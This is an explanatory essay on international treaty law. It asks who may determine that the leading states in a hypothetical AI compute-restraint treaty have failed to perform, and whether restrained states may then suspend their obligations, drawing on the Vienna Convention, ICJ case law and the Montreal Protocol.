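# Who Decides That an Advantaged Treaty Party Has Failed to Perform: Self-Judged and Collective Suspension of AI Restraint

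## What is being decided, and why does it matter who decides?

An AI restraint agreement is a treaty in which states promise to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence, for example by capping the computing power used to train a new model. No such treaty is in force. In the autumn of 2026 there was only a voluntary accord between the White House and American technology companies, a plan by Washington and Beijing for a channel to report AI incidents, and an appeal by twenty countries and the European Union to keep AI under human control. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* pointed out that neither the United States nor China signed that appeal. Researchers have drafted fuller treaties, and anyone who drafts one has to explain why a state without frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) should promise not to build any.

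The usual proposal is to offer states outside the front rank of AI something in exchange for joining an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could persuade them to join. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three things that could be shared, which are resources, access and profits. The leading states could also promise some restraint of their own. The obvious model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes its core bargain as one in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that accept international safeguards.

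The leading states are those that keep the advantage and owe something for it, and the restrained states are those that hold back. A restrained state performs from the first day by leaving something undone, while a leading state performs by delivering what it owes year after year, and deliveries can shrink, come late or stop. When they do, the obvious response for the restrained states is suspension, which means they stop holding back until the deliveries resume. Before suspension can be lawful, somebody has to decide that the leading states failed to perform. This decision is called the determination, and the two sides will rarely agree about who should make it.

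An invented treaty has 45 parties, made up of five leading states and 40 restrained states. The restrained states have promised not to train any AI model above a fixed limit of computing power. In return, the leading states have promised them a yearly quota of computing access, meaning time on the AI chips in the leading states' data centres. One year, the 40 complain that only half of the quota arrived. The five say they withheld the rest for security reasons.

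Computing access is also what a state needs to do what the treaty forbids. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that states may find ways to subvert the monitoring that separates permitted from prohibited uses of AI chips. A leading state that suspects a hidden training run has a reason to cut off the supply, but one that wants the chips for its own companies has a reason to claim that suspicion. The two sides may also honestly disagree about the danger. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, starts from the premise that governments in developed and developing countries see the risks of AI very differently.

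### Suspending, leaving and ending

A state that suspends a treaty duty stops performing it for a time but remains a party. A state that withdraws leaves the treaty, which continues among the others. Termination ends the treaty for everyone. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for agreements between states, distinguishes the three. In the text that the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) reproduces, a material (serious) breach of a two-party treaty gives the other side a ground for "terminating the treaty or suspending its operation in whole or in part". The British print, FCDO (1980), lists termination, withdrawal and suspension separately in the heading of the article on procedure.

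Governments have both suspended and withdrawn from treaties, and have quarrelled over both. Russia alleged American non-compliance with New START, a treaty limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear arms, and announced that it was suspending its participation. North Korea declared in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal, and the United States, among others, regards North Korea as a party in violation. There is no agreed way to settle whether North Korea is still a party. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts both episodes while working out how an AI agreement should end, but expressly leaves aside what should happen when the other parties reject a withdrawal as inconsistent with the treaty.

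For the 40, suspension has a clear advantage over withdrawal. It puts pressure on the five, and the 40 can resume their restraint once the quota arrives in full. A state that withdraws also gives up its claim to the quota.

A suspension may be harder to reverse than it appears. Barnett argues that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, deleting it does not restore the earlier position, because other states cannot verify that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many chips, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster. Barnett therefore rates the development of such models as almost impossible to reverse, and adds that nobody can say in advance when it becomes irreversible. This applies only to models that could do catastrophic harm or help to build others that would, and a state with few chips will not produce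 one in a fortnight. Finke cites around four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date. A brief suspension by a state without the hardware is therefore mostly a legal signal. A long suspension, or one by a state that already has the hardware, could permanently end that state's restraint, whatever it promises about resuming.

### Four questions inside one complaint

"You gave us only half" sounds like a single claim. A body that had to rule on it would need to answer four questions:

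- What did the leading states owe?
- Did they deliver it?
- Is the shortfall grave enough to justify an answer in kind?
- What may the restrained states do about it?

In the invented treaty, the sides mainly dispute whether the five owed the full quota in a year when they saw a security risk, which depends on how the text is read. They hardly dispute the amount that arrived. If they did, the evidence would be usage logs held in data centres in the leading states. Reasonable governments will also differ on whether a shortfall of half the quota in a single year is serious. The last question, how the 40 may respond, has the widest range of answers. They might stop filing reports, refuse inspections, or train a model above the limit, and the treaty might let all 40 take these steps together or let each state take them alone.

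The same body need not answer all four. In the nuclear system, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, which then deal with the consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* borrows this arrangement for AI. Unusual computing use, missing reports or oversized training runs would trigger closer scrutiny. Serious or repeated violations would go to an enforcement body, after which states could cut off access to shared computing. These triggers all concern the conduct of AI users. Enforcement in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise targets states that build what the treaty prohibits. A complaint by the 40 would instead be against the suppliers. The better-known precedent for that is the Montreal Protocol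 on the ozone layer, which sends such complaints to a meeting of all its parties.

Drafters can also merge two of the questions. Suppose the invented treaty allowed suspension whenever deliveries fell below a stated share of the quota. The drafters would have settled in advance how grave a shortfall must be, so it would be enough to measure deliveries. Finke notes that the easier such a condition is to verify, the less accurately it tends to track what the parties care about. A numerical trigger would allow suspension over a shortfall even if the five had caught one of the 40 preparing a forbidden training run, but not if the five delivered every promised hour on chips too old to be useful.

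When a treaty doesn't make clear who decides what, the parties end up arguing about who may judge the facts instead of the facts themselves. This happened over Iraq, when states disagreed about whether a Security Council resolution allowed force after a further material breach. A commentary for FindLaw observed that China, France and Russia read the resolution as preserving their veto over any use of force, while the other Council members' reading seemed to let the United States and Britain decide on their own. That dispute concerned war rather than the suspension of a treaty duty, but the structure is the same. Under the first reading, a veto-holder could block a justified response, and under the second, two interested states could launch an unjustified one.

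### Two ways to get it wrong

Both dangers have a counterpart in the invented treaty. If the five invoked security as a pretext and the procedure denies the 40 their right to suspend, the error is a blocked suspension. If the five had good grounds under the treaty for withholding the computing access and some of the 40 suspend anyway, the error is an unjustified suspension.

Whoever decides cannot see directly whether a party has failed to perform, and must judge from logs, intelligence that the five may be unwilling to show, and statements from interested governments. A treaty can make a finding of failure easier or harder to reach, but a rule that removes one error tends to produce the other. If each of the 40 may decide for itself, no real failure goes unanswered for lack of permission, but a government that simply wants to build a model can use any missing hour of computing as an excuse.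 If suspension needs the consent of the five, the rule stops that government but also stops one with an honest complaint.

Finke's grading of ways to relax or leave an AI agreement shows a similar pattern, though it reflects one researcher's qualitative judgement and concerns exit in general rather than replies to a breach. Finke rates a clause that lets a state withdraw by citing extraordinary events high on preserving sovereignty and low on accuracy. Finke rates conditions tied to real progress in safety and preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on sovereignty.

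Better evidence reduces both errors, and so does a decider with no stake in the answer, if the parties can find one. How much of one error a treaty must accept to avoid the other depends on the quality of the evidence and on how often leading states fail to perform.

Wrongly blocking a suspension is probably not a safer mistake than wrongly allowing one, even though the AI restraint formally remains in force. Finke expects a signatory to become more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, especially where the parties have no technical means of halting one another's AI development. A government that cannot suspend lawfully may cheat or refuse to join. Blocking suspension then secures no restraint from that government and loses the openness of a notified suspension. The harm from an unfounded suspension is easier to see. Barnett thinks that states will accept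 prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same, so one unfounded suspension can weaken everyone else's reason to hold back, and it may be impossible to recall the models that result.

### When the deciding body cannot decide

A treaty's deadlock rule sets what happens when the deciding body reaches no decision. This rule can affect the outcome more than the rules on who has a vote, how many votes a decision takes and who has a veto, though much of the argument about treaty design concerns those voting rules. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), call it the "reversion rule" and distinguish two main versions. In one, the existing arrangement continues, and in the other, each state goes back to deciding for itself.

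Their best example is the economic sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Before the sanctions were imposed, any permanent member could have prevented them. Afterwards they continued unless the Council voted to lift them, which took the same nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place. The power to decide had passed from the sceptics to the proponents without any change in the voting rule. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, works in much the same way. Adding a species to the list that bans trade in it, or removing it, takes two-thirds of the votes, so a minority of just over one-third can keep a listed species where it is.

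Hovi and Sprinz write about making and unmaking regulations, but a determination of non-performance is a collective decision too. Suppose the invented treaty required all 45 parties to agree before anyone could suspend, with every duty continuing until they did. The 40 would then need the votes of the five, who are unlikely to find against themselves. If a suspension instead took effect when a restrained state gave notice, and stood until all 45 agreed that it had no basis, the five would need the vote of the state that suspended. The same unanimity rule therefore favors opposite sides depending on the default. A simple majority would not solve the problem, because the 40 outnumber the five and would be judging their own complaint.

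Deadlock is also more likely than treaty texts alone would indicate. According to database figures that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce, international environmental regimes formally required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but in practice states decided that way in 79%. AI treaties may differ, but drafters who include a majority vote can't count on the parties using it.

The default matters more the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The more computing power a country has, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier if it secretly resumes work, so the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later, and any delay in responding comes out of that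 time. These figures depend on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, and Gan is concerned with a secret breakout rather than an unmet quota. Still, a committee that takes six months to reach a finding would be tolerable at the start of such a pause but too slow two years later.

The 40 restrained states face a related problem. The treaty has to settle whether, while a complaint is pending, they must keep holding back for half of what they were promised or may stop. If the body hearing the complaint meets once a year and can adjourn the item to its next session, a deadlock leaves the restrained states performing until the body takes up their complaint, even if no written rule says so.

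## What may a state do when the treaty says nothing?

Suppose the invented treaty sets out the 40 states' restraint and the five states' quota but has no clause on what follows if the quota does not arrive. Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. Under Article 42, a state may suspend a treaty only on a ground found in the treaty or the Convention. For a state still waiting for what others promised it, that ground is breach, under Article 60. Drafters can replace these defaults with their own rule, as in the Montreal Protocol.

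Some governments never joined the Convention, including the United States, which would surely be a leading state and which signed but did not ratify. Most of the relevant rules bind the United States anyway as customary law, the general practice that states accept as law. The International Court of Justice (1997) relied on custom in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Hungary had made the treaty with Czechoslovakia, Slovakia's predecessor, before either ratified the Convention, but the Court could still apply Articles 60 to 62 because they match customary law in many respects. It was more cautious about the procedure in Articles 65 to 67. It noted that both governments thought these articles at least generally reflected custom, and added that the right length of notice varies from case to case. A leading state outside the Convention could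 therefore argue that the Convention's exact notice periods do not bind it.

### What counts as a material breach

Article 60 covers only a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared the draft of the Convention, explained its reasoning in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966). Its members agreed unanimously to limit the right to serious breaches, but they avoided the word "fundamental" because readers might have taken it to cover only a treaty's central purposes. They pointed out that a lesser provision may have been a major reason for a state to join. So if the five argue that the treaty exists to prevent dangerous AI and that the quota is a side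 payment, the 40 can reply that they would not have signed without the quota. But the test still refers to the treaty's object or purpose, so drafters who want the quota to count should list access to computing among the purposes in the opening articles.

The test depends on how important the provision is and does not mention the size of the violation. Under a literal reading, a leading state that delivered 99% of the quota would be in material breach, but a tribunal is unlikely to go that far. The Commission recalled the Tacna-Arica arbitration, in which Peru argued that Chile had prevented a promised plebiscite in a disputed territory and that this released Peru from the clause providing for it. The arbitrator, President Coolidge, held that only conditions serious enough to frustrate the purpose of the agreement could have that effect, and that Peru had not shown them. A tribunal could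 rule either way on a shortfall of half the quota in a single year.

### Who may suspend under Article 60

When a treaty has more than two parties, Article 60 lets the others respond together or, in two situations, lets one of them respond alone.

The other parties can respond together only if they all agree. They may then suspend or end the treaty, either in their relations with the defaulting state or among all parties. The defaulting state has no vote, so it cannot veto the response. But the rule assumes a single defaulting state, and the 40 are accusing five. If all five count as defaulters, the 40 must agree unanimously, and one restrained state that depends on a leading state for its defence can block the rest. If only three of the five cut deliveries, the other two also have a vote. Nobody is assigned to decide which leading states are in default, although that decision determines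 who votes.

The International Court of Justice considered a collective finding of breach in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate. In 1966 the UN General Assembly decided that South Africa had failed in its duties and that the mandate was over, and in 1970 the Security Council declared the continued South African presence illegal. South Africa objected that the mandate contained no power to revoke it for misconduct. The Court answered that the right to end a treaty for material breach comes from general law, so a treaty's silence does not exclude it, and that using the right does not require the wrongdoer's consent. It also rejected the objection that the Assembly had no power to make such a finding. The opinion is good authority that silence does not leave the 40 without a remedy. It is weaker support for judgment by a vote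 of the parties, because the Assembly was acting as the mandate's supervisor and the invented treaty has no equivalent. Despite the opinion, South Africa stayed until Namibia became independent in 1990.

A party "specially affected" by the breach may invoke it alone to suspend the treaty, wholly or in part, between itself and the defaulting state. The Commission thought it unfair for a defaulting state to keep enforcing a treaty against the state it had injured. A restrained state whose universities had planned their research around the missing computing time could claim to be specially affected. If all 40 lost the same half of their computing time, the five will say that none of the 40 was specially affected.

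A larger obstacle is that a state cannot suspend its restraint towards only some parties. A restrained state can stop sending its reports to the five, or turn away their inspectors, while still cooperating with everyone else. But if it trains a forbidden model, it also breaks the restraint it owes to the other 39, which have done nothing wrong.

The Commission had met this problem in disarmament treaties. If one party arms, another can't drop its own limits towards the violator without breaking its promise to everyone else, but it may need to arm to protect itself. Article 60 therefore lets any party other than the defaulting state suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", which means towards all the others at once. This applies only if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance. The Commission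 intended a party in this position to be able to act without first asking the rest.

The 1966 draft gave any other party the right "to suspend", but governments changed this in the final text to the right "to invoke the breach as a ground for suspending". The Commission had already used the longer wording for two-party treaties, to make clear that a state may not simply announce its conclusion and that the parties must settle a dispute over a breach peacefully. So even a state relying on radical change must follow the notice procedure.

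Whether this rule covers AI restraint depends on which promise the leading states broke. If the five had also promised to cap their own training runs and one of them exceeded the cap, the case would closely resemble a breach of a disarmament treaty, because every other party would be holding back while a rival moved ahead. But a shortfall in computing time makes no party more dangerous and hardly changes the position of the leading states, and the rule requires a change for every party.

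The 40 can reply that the condition concerns the character of the treaty, so a material breach of any provision of a disarmament treaty is enough to meet it. The Commission's commentary weighs against this reading, since it describes cases in which the breach itself changes every party's position, and the Commission was concerned with a state facing an armed violator. The 40 could also claim that the five are using the withheld chips to train their own models, which widens the gap that the quota was supposed to make tolerable. This reply is better, but the 40 would need evidence of what ran in the leading states' data centres.

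### Notice, objection and deadlock

Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach must notify the other parties, stating what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, it may suspend by sending a formal written instrument under Article 67. Article 68 lets it withdraw the notice or the instrument at any time before that document takes effect.

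In the invented treaty, at least one of the five would certainly object. The parties must then look for a solution by the means listed in the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, any party to the dispute may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Each side appoints two conciliators within 60 days, and those four have another 60 days to choose a chair. The commission reports within twelve months, and its findings of fact and law are not binding. The Convention lets one side take a dispute to the International Court without the other's agreement only if the dispute concerns peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override.

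If the objection comes at the end of the three months, these periods add up to about 31 months. In Gan's model of a pause between two rivals, the weaker country's catch-up time falls by more than half in 24 months.

The Convention does not say whether the complaining state must keep performing in the meantime. The natural reading is that it must, since Article 65 expressly allows it to go ahead with its proposed measure only when nobody has objected. The drafting history is clearer about what happens after the procedure fails. The International Law Commission saw that if ending a treaty required the other side's consent, the objecting state would control the outcome, just as the complaining state would if its word were enough. Some members wanted compulsory reference to the International Court, while others thought governments would not accept it. The Commission settled on notice and peaceful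 settlement, and stated that after a deadlock each government would have to assess the situation and act as good faith required. In Hovi and Sprinz's terms, the reversion rule returns the decision to the individual state. The conciliation procedure, which is not in the 1966 draft, delays that decision but does not change who makes it.

Article 65 also gives states a way around the notice period. A state that stopped performing without notice may still give notice when another party demands performance or accuses it of a violation. The Commission justified this with cases such as error or impossibility, in which a state may not have thought of its legal ground until another party complained. But the wording also covers breach, so a restrained state could stop performing first and give notice only when challenged.

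A state that suspends a treaty remains subject to any court or council whose jurisdiction it has already accepted. In 1971, after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and destroyed it, India barred Pakistani aircraft from its airspace. Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which hears disputes under the 1944 aviation treaties. India argued that the Council had nothing to apply because the treaties were no longer in operation between the two countries, partly because Pakistan had breached them. On appeal in 1972, the International Court of Justice held that the Council had jurisdiction. It reasoned that dispute clauses would be useless if a state could disable them by claiming suspension, and that testing such a claim may be the purpose of the clause. India could act on its own view of the breaches, but it could not prevent others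 from reviewing that view. The Court did not decide whether India was right about the breaches.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary tried to end a treaty before the other party had breached it. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube together. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded with a substitute called Variant C, which would divert the river into a bypass canal. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later, mainly because of Variant C. Czechoslovakia did not divert the river until October. The International Court of Justice held that building the works was lawful and only the diversion broke the treaty, so Hungary had no breach to invoke in May. Hungary could not have relied on the diversion even after it happened, because its own earlier wrongful conduct had led to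 it. The treaty remained in force even though both countries had failed to perform it.

The Slovak Spectator (1997) reported that the International Court of Justice voted 14 to 1 that Hungary had no right to stop its works and 11 to 4 that its notice did not end the treaty. The ruling came more than five years after Hungary gave notice. One judge called the majority's reasoning about timing erroneous. The case concerned termination, but suspension depends on the same definition of breach.

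During a lawful suspension, Article 72 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* still requires the parties to refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. This is stricter than the 1966 draft, which prohibited only acts that would tend to make resumption impossible. For AI restraint, this duty could matter more than anything in Article 60. If Barnett is right that nobody can verify the deletion of a dangerous model, then training one during a suspension arguably obstructs resumption, and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) almost certainly does. The restrained state would answer that the treaty is not really suspended if it still may not train such a model. A possible compromise is to let the state train above the limit but require it to keep the resulting model under seal or open to inspectors. No court has had to decide how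 Article 72 applies to an act that is irreversible in this way.

### Countermeasures

A state can also respond without suspending or ending the treaty, by taking countermeasures. These are acts that would normally break international law but are excused because they respond to another state's breach and aim to bring that state back into compliance. The breach does not have to be material, and the duty that the injured state stops performing can come from a different treaty. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice said that only a material breach of the treaty itself could have entitled Hungary to end it, but that violations of other rules might have justified countermeasures.

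The question of who judges a breach came up in the Air Services arbitration of 1978. Pan Am wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris and switch to a smaller aircraft in London. France thought the two countries' 1946 air agreement did not allow the switch, and French police stopped the passengers from leaving the plane in Paris. The United States responded with an order against Air France's flights between Los Angeles and Paris, but the order never took effect because the governments agreed to arbitrate. The tribunal sided with the United States on the change of aircraft and held that its response was lawful in principle. According to the tribunal, each state decides for itself what its legal position is towards others, and a state that believes another has broken a duty may respond with countermeasures of roughly equivalent weight. It need not wait for negotiations to end, although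 it has less freedom to take countermeasures once a tribunal is in a position to act.

In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission turned this practice into a set of conditions. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, and except for urgent steps it must announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The Commission's commentary adds that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it has misjudged the other side's conduct, it must answer for its own breach, even if it acted in good faith. Under a self-judging clause, by contrast, good faith may be enough. Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959), written when he was the Commission's special rapporteur, proposed a stricter condition at the outset, allowing reprisals of this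 kind only when the breach "has been established or is manifest".

A state can be right that the other side broke the treaty and still respond unlawfully. Slovakia argued before the Court that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube could be justified as a countermeasure, and Hungary had broken the treaty. The Court still found the diversion unlawful, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river and was disproportionate. A restrained state that answered a half-empty quota by training a frontier model would risk the same finding. A countermeasure also excuses a breach only towards the wrongdoer, so here too the state would still owe its duty to the other 39.

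### Is there a separate exception of non-performance?

An older idea from contract law, the "exception of non-performance" (*exceptio inadimpleti contractus*), would spare the 40 most of these difficulties. Under it, a party need not perform its side while the other is failing to perform. It requires no notice, no unanimous vote and no finding that the breach was material.

In 1937, Belgium and the Netherlands brought a dispute over water from the river Meuse before the Permanent Court of International Justice. Belgium argued that it should be free of one provision of their 1863 treaty because the Dutch had already broken that provision, though it did not want to end the treaty. The Court found no Dutch violation and so did not rule on the argument. Judge Anzilotti, dissenting, called the principle behind Belgium's argument "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that international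 law had to apply it.

Fitzmaurice drafted a rule that treated reciprocity as a condition the law implies in treaties, so that one party's failure justifies "an equivalent and corresponding non-performance" by the others for as long as the failure lasts. In a treaty with many parties, the others could direct their response only at the party in default. The rule would not apply to "integral" treaties, whose duties do not depend on what other parties do, such as social or humanitarian treaties. He classed any response that did not correspond to the original failure as a reprisal, which had to meet the stricter conditions.

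The Commission never adopted this exception as a separate article. In its 1966 commentary, it gave the same idea, that a party can't demand performance while withholding its own, as the reason for the right in what became Article 60. On one view, Article 60 therefore absorbed the exception. There would be little point in requiring a material breach and three months' notice if a state could stop performing over any breach without notice, and Article 42 allows suspension only on grounds found in the treaty or the Convention. The opposing argument is that declining to perform one duty for a while does not suspend the treaty's operation, so Articles 42 and 60 do not cover it. The Commission's 2001 commentary left some room for this argument by treating the exception as a feature of certain mutual obligations and not listing it among the general excuses for breach.

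In 2011 the International Court of Justice left open whether the exception exists. Under an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece had promised not to object if its northern neighbour applied to join international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece opposed its neighbour's invitation to join NATO, and the Court found that this broke the Accord. Greece argued in the alternative that its neighbour had broken the Accord first, and relied on the exception, on Article 60 and on countermeasures. The Court accepted only one earlier breach, an army unit's use of a prohibited symbol, which had ended in 2004. That breach was not material, and Greece had not shown that its objection in 2008 was a response to it. The Court did not rule on the exception because Greece failed even on its own account of it. Judge Simma, writing separately, thought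 that Article 60 had left the exception no independent role.

A restrained state should not build its case on the exception. Even Fitzmaurice's generous version requires the response to correspond to the failure. If the five broke a promise to limit their own training, the 40 could plausibly stop limiting theirs. If the five failed to deliver computing time, the corresponding response would be to withhold something similar, but the 40 have no quota to withhold. They could argue that they accepted restraint in exchange for access, so the two correspond. That may describe the bargain fairly, but it stretches Fitzmaurice's wording and does not release the 40 from their obligations to one another.

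### The invented treaty without a suspension clause

Suppose the five announce in June that they will deliver only half of this year's quota, and one restrained state wants to respond immediately. Under the reasoning in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, it is too early, because the treaty sets a yearly quota and the five can still make up the difference by December. The state could call the announcement a repudiation, but a leading state that says it will resume next year has a good defense. The drafters could easily bring the date of breach forward by requiring quarterly deliveries. Waiting too long also carries a risk. Under Article 45, a state that goes along with the situation after learning the facts can lose the right to invoke a breach, so several years of half-quotas without protest could count against it.

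The five face the same questions, because by withholding computing for security reasons they too have judged for themselves that they may stop performing. If the treaty has no security exception, they need a ground in general law and should have given notice. Their best ground would be a secret training run by one of the 40. That fits the radical-change rule far better than an undelivered quota does, because a hidden frontier model alters the position of every party. General law therefore makes it easier for a leading state to suspend alone over a forbidden model than for a restrained state to do so over an undelivered quota. If the complaining state was also cheating, its own wrong would defeat its claim, as Hungary's did.

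The five might instead plead an emergency. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice explained that necessity can excuse a state for failing to perform but does not end the treaty. The treaty may lie dormant during the emergency, but the duty to perform revives as soon as the emergency is over. A leading state that used computing for an emergency in March would owe the quota again once that emergency had passed.

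For a restrained state, the safest response is to suspend only obligations that it owes to the five and to no one else. It can stop sending them reports or suspend their inspections, and tell them that it will resume when the computing arrives. This is easy to reverse and leaves its obligations to the other 39 intact. But it may be too mild to change a leading state's behavior, and it reduces what outsiders can see of the restrained state's AI work, which may alarm other parties more than the missing quota does. Going above the training limit would put real pressure on the five, but the legal basis for doing so is weak unless a leading state has broken its own restraint.

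A court may never rule on whether a state suspended a treaty by mistake. International courts need the consent of both sides, and a treaty that omits suspension may well omit a dispute clause too. The penalty would then come from the other parties, who could treat the mistaken suspension as a breach and respond with countermeasures. The five could cut off the remaining half of the quota. The restrained state has no comparable response if the five misjudge, so acting at one's own risk is riskier for a state that depends on the others' deliveries than for the states that make them.

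## How does the Montreal Protocol put the decision to the Meeting of the Parties?

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A revision agreed in London in 1990 added a clause for developing countries that cannot keep to the phase-out because promised money and technology fell short. Such a country notifies the secretariat, and the Meeting of the Parties, the regular conference of all member states, must decide what to do. Under general treaty law, the country would instead have to show a material breach, identify the states in default, and suspend its obligations at its own risk.

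### What each side promised

A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals on the original list could become an "Article 5 party", named after the article that sets its special terms. The main concession gave these parties ten extra years to meet the London phase-out dates. UNEP's *Article 5*, the UN Environment Programme's current text, has a similar delay for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a newer family of coolants. On the standard schedule, developing countries must hold their HFC use at or below a baseline from 2024 and cut it to 20% of that baseline by 2045. The clause on missing money and technology also covers these duties.

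Extra time alone did not persuade many governments. Rajan's doctoral thesis, *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues* (1994), reports that only 26 of 130 eligible developing countries had joined shortly before the London conference. India and China had not. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) puts developing countries' share of world consumption at the time below 16%, but one study projected that India's use would double between 1990 and 1996 if nothing restrained it. The industrial countries needed restraint from states that had done little of the damage but could do much more. The five leading states in the invented AI treaty want roughly the same from the other 40.

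In return, the industrial countries made two promises in the London amendment, UNEP's *Annex II* (1990). Under Article 10, they pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Under Article 10A, every party must take "every practicable step" to get the best available substitutes to developing countries quickly and on fair terms. The Fund started with $160 million for three years, and the parties agreed to add $80 million when more countries joined, particularly India and China.

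It is much easier to check whether a government has paid its share than whether it has taken every practicable step. Private companies owned the substitutes, so a government could try to get them transferred, fail, and still claim to have kept its promise.

### From a notice to a decision

Under paragraph 5 of Article 5, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations, and their implementation of those obligations, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the financial help and the technology transfer.

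Under paragraph 6, any Article 5 party, which must be a developing country, may notify the secretariat "at any time" that it cannot carry out some or all of its phase-out duties. It must claim that it has taken "all practicable steps" and that it is failing because of inadequate implementation of Articles 10 and 10A, but the paragraph does not require evidence. Each country notifies for itself, although nothing prevents many countries from sending the same letter on the same day. The secretariat must forward the notice to all parties "forthwith" and has no power to reject a weak claim.

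The notifying country does not have to accuse anyone of a breach. If every industrial government had pressed its chemical companies to license their substitutes and the companies had refused, no government would clearly have broken Article 10A. A developing country could still call the implementation inadequate because no technology had arrived. The industrial countries would answer that they had implemented the article by doing what it requires. The word "effective" in paragraph 5 helps the developing country, since it suggests that results count as well as efforts. The complaint also concerns the whole arrangement's performance, so the parties can vote without first settling which donors are in default.

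The parties must then consider the notice at their next Meeting, give "due recognition" to paragraph 5, and "decide upon appropriate action", which the clause does not define. The Meeting could presumably find more money, press for technology, allow a slower phase-out, or conclude that the country could have complied. A slower phase-out may take longer to arrange than the other responses. Under the consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), parties must receive any proposal to adjust the control schedule at least six months before the Meeting that votes on it, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive the decision.

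Under paragraph 7, no one may invoke the Protocol's non-compliance procedures against the notifying country between its notice and the Meeting that is to decide on it, and the Meeting can extend this period. The protection begins without a vote, so the industrial countries cannot prevent it. Because the Meeting convenes about once a year, the initial protection can last from a few weeks to nearly twelve months, depending on how soon the next Meeting is.

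The standstill covers only the procedures created under Article 8 of the Protocol. Parties can also take disputes through Article 11 of the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (not the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Paragraph 7 does not mention that route or expressly rule out countermeasures by individual states, although a state that took them during a standstill would have trouble defending them as consistent with that paragraph.

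Under paragraph 4, a developing country that cannot obtain enough of the controlled chemicals before its own limits begin may notify the secretariat, and the next Meeting must again decide on appropriate action. There is no standstill, because a country whose limits have not begun cannot yet have broken them. For an AI treaty, paragraph 4 may be the closer match to a complaint about missing computing time, since it deals directly with something a country needs and cannot get.

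### How the wording changed in 1990

Before India asked for a procedure, it wanted developing countries to be free of all limits on CFC use, a position it took in 1989 with a proposed review by 1999. According to Rajan, other developing countries refused to support this because of the evidence of ozone loss, but they agreed to reject a faster phase-out unless it came with technology and money. That November, they jointly proposed linking their compliance to both.

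The negotiators' draft of March 1990, in UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting*, contained a stronger version of that link. A bracketed passage, which the negotiators had not yet agreed on, made "the obligation" of developing countries to comply "subject to" the transfer of technology and financial assistance. Under the same draft, industrial countries would undertake to transfer technology "on a preferential and non-commercial basis". The draft provided for a review in 1999 of the developing countries' situation, but not for notice, a standstill or a vote when an individual country complained. A country that had received nothing could have concluded for itself that its obligation had not begun.

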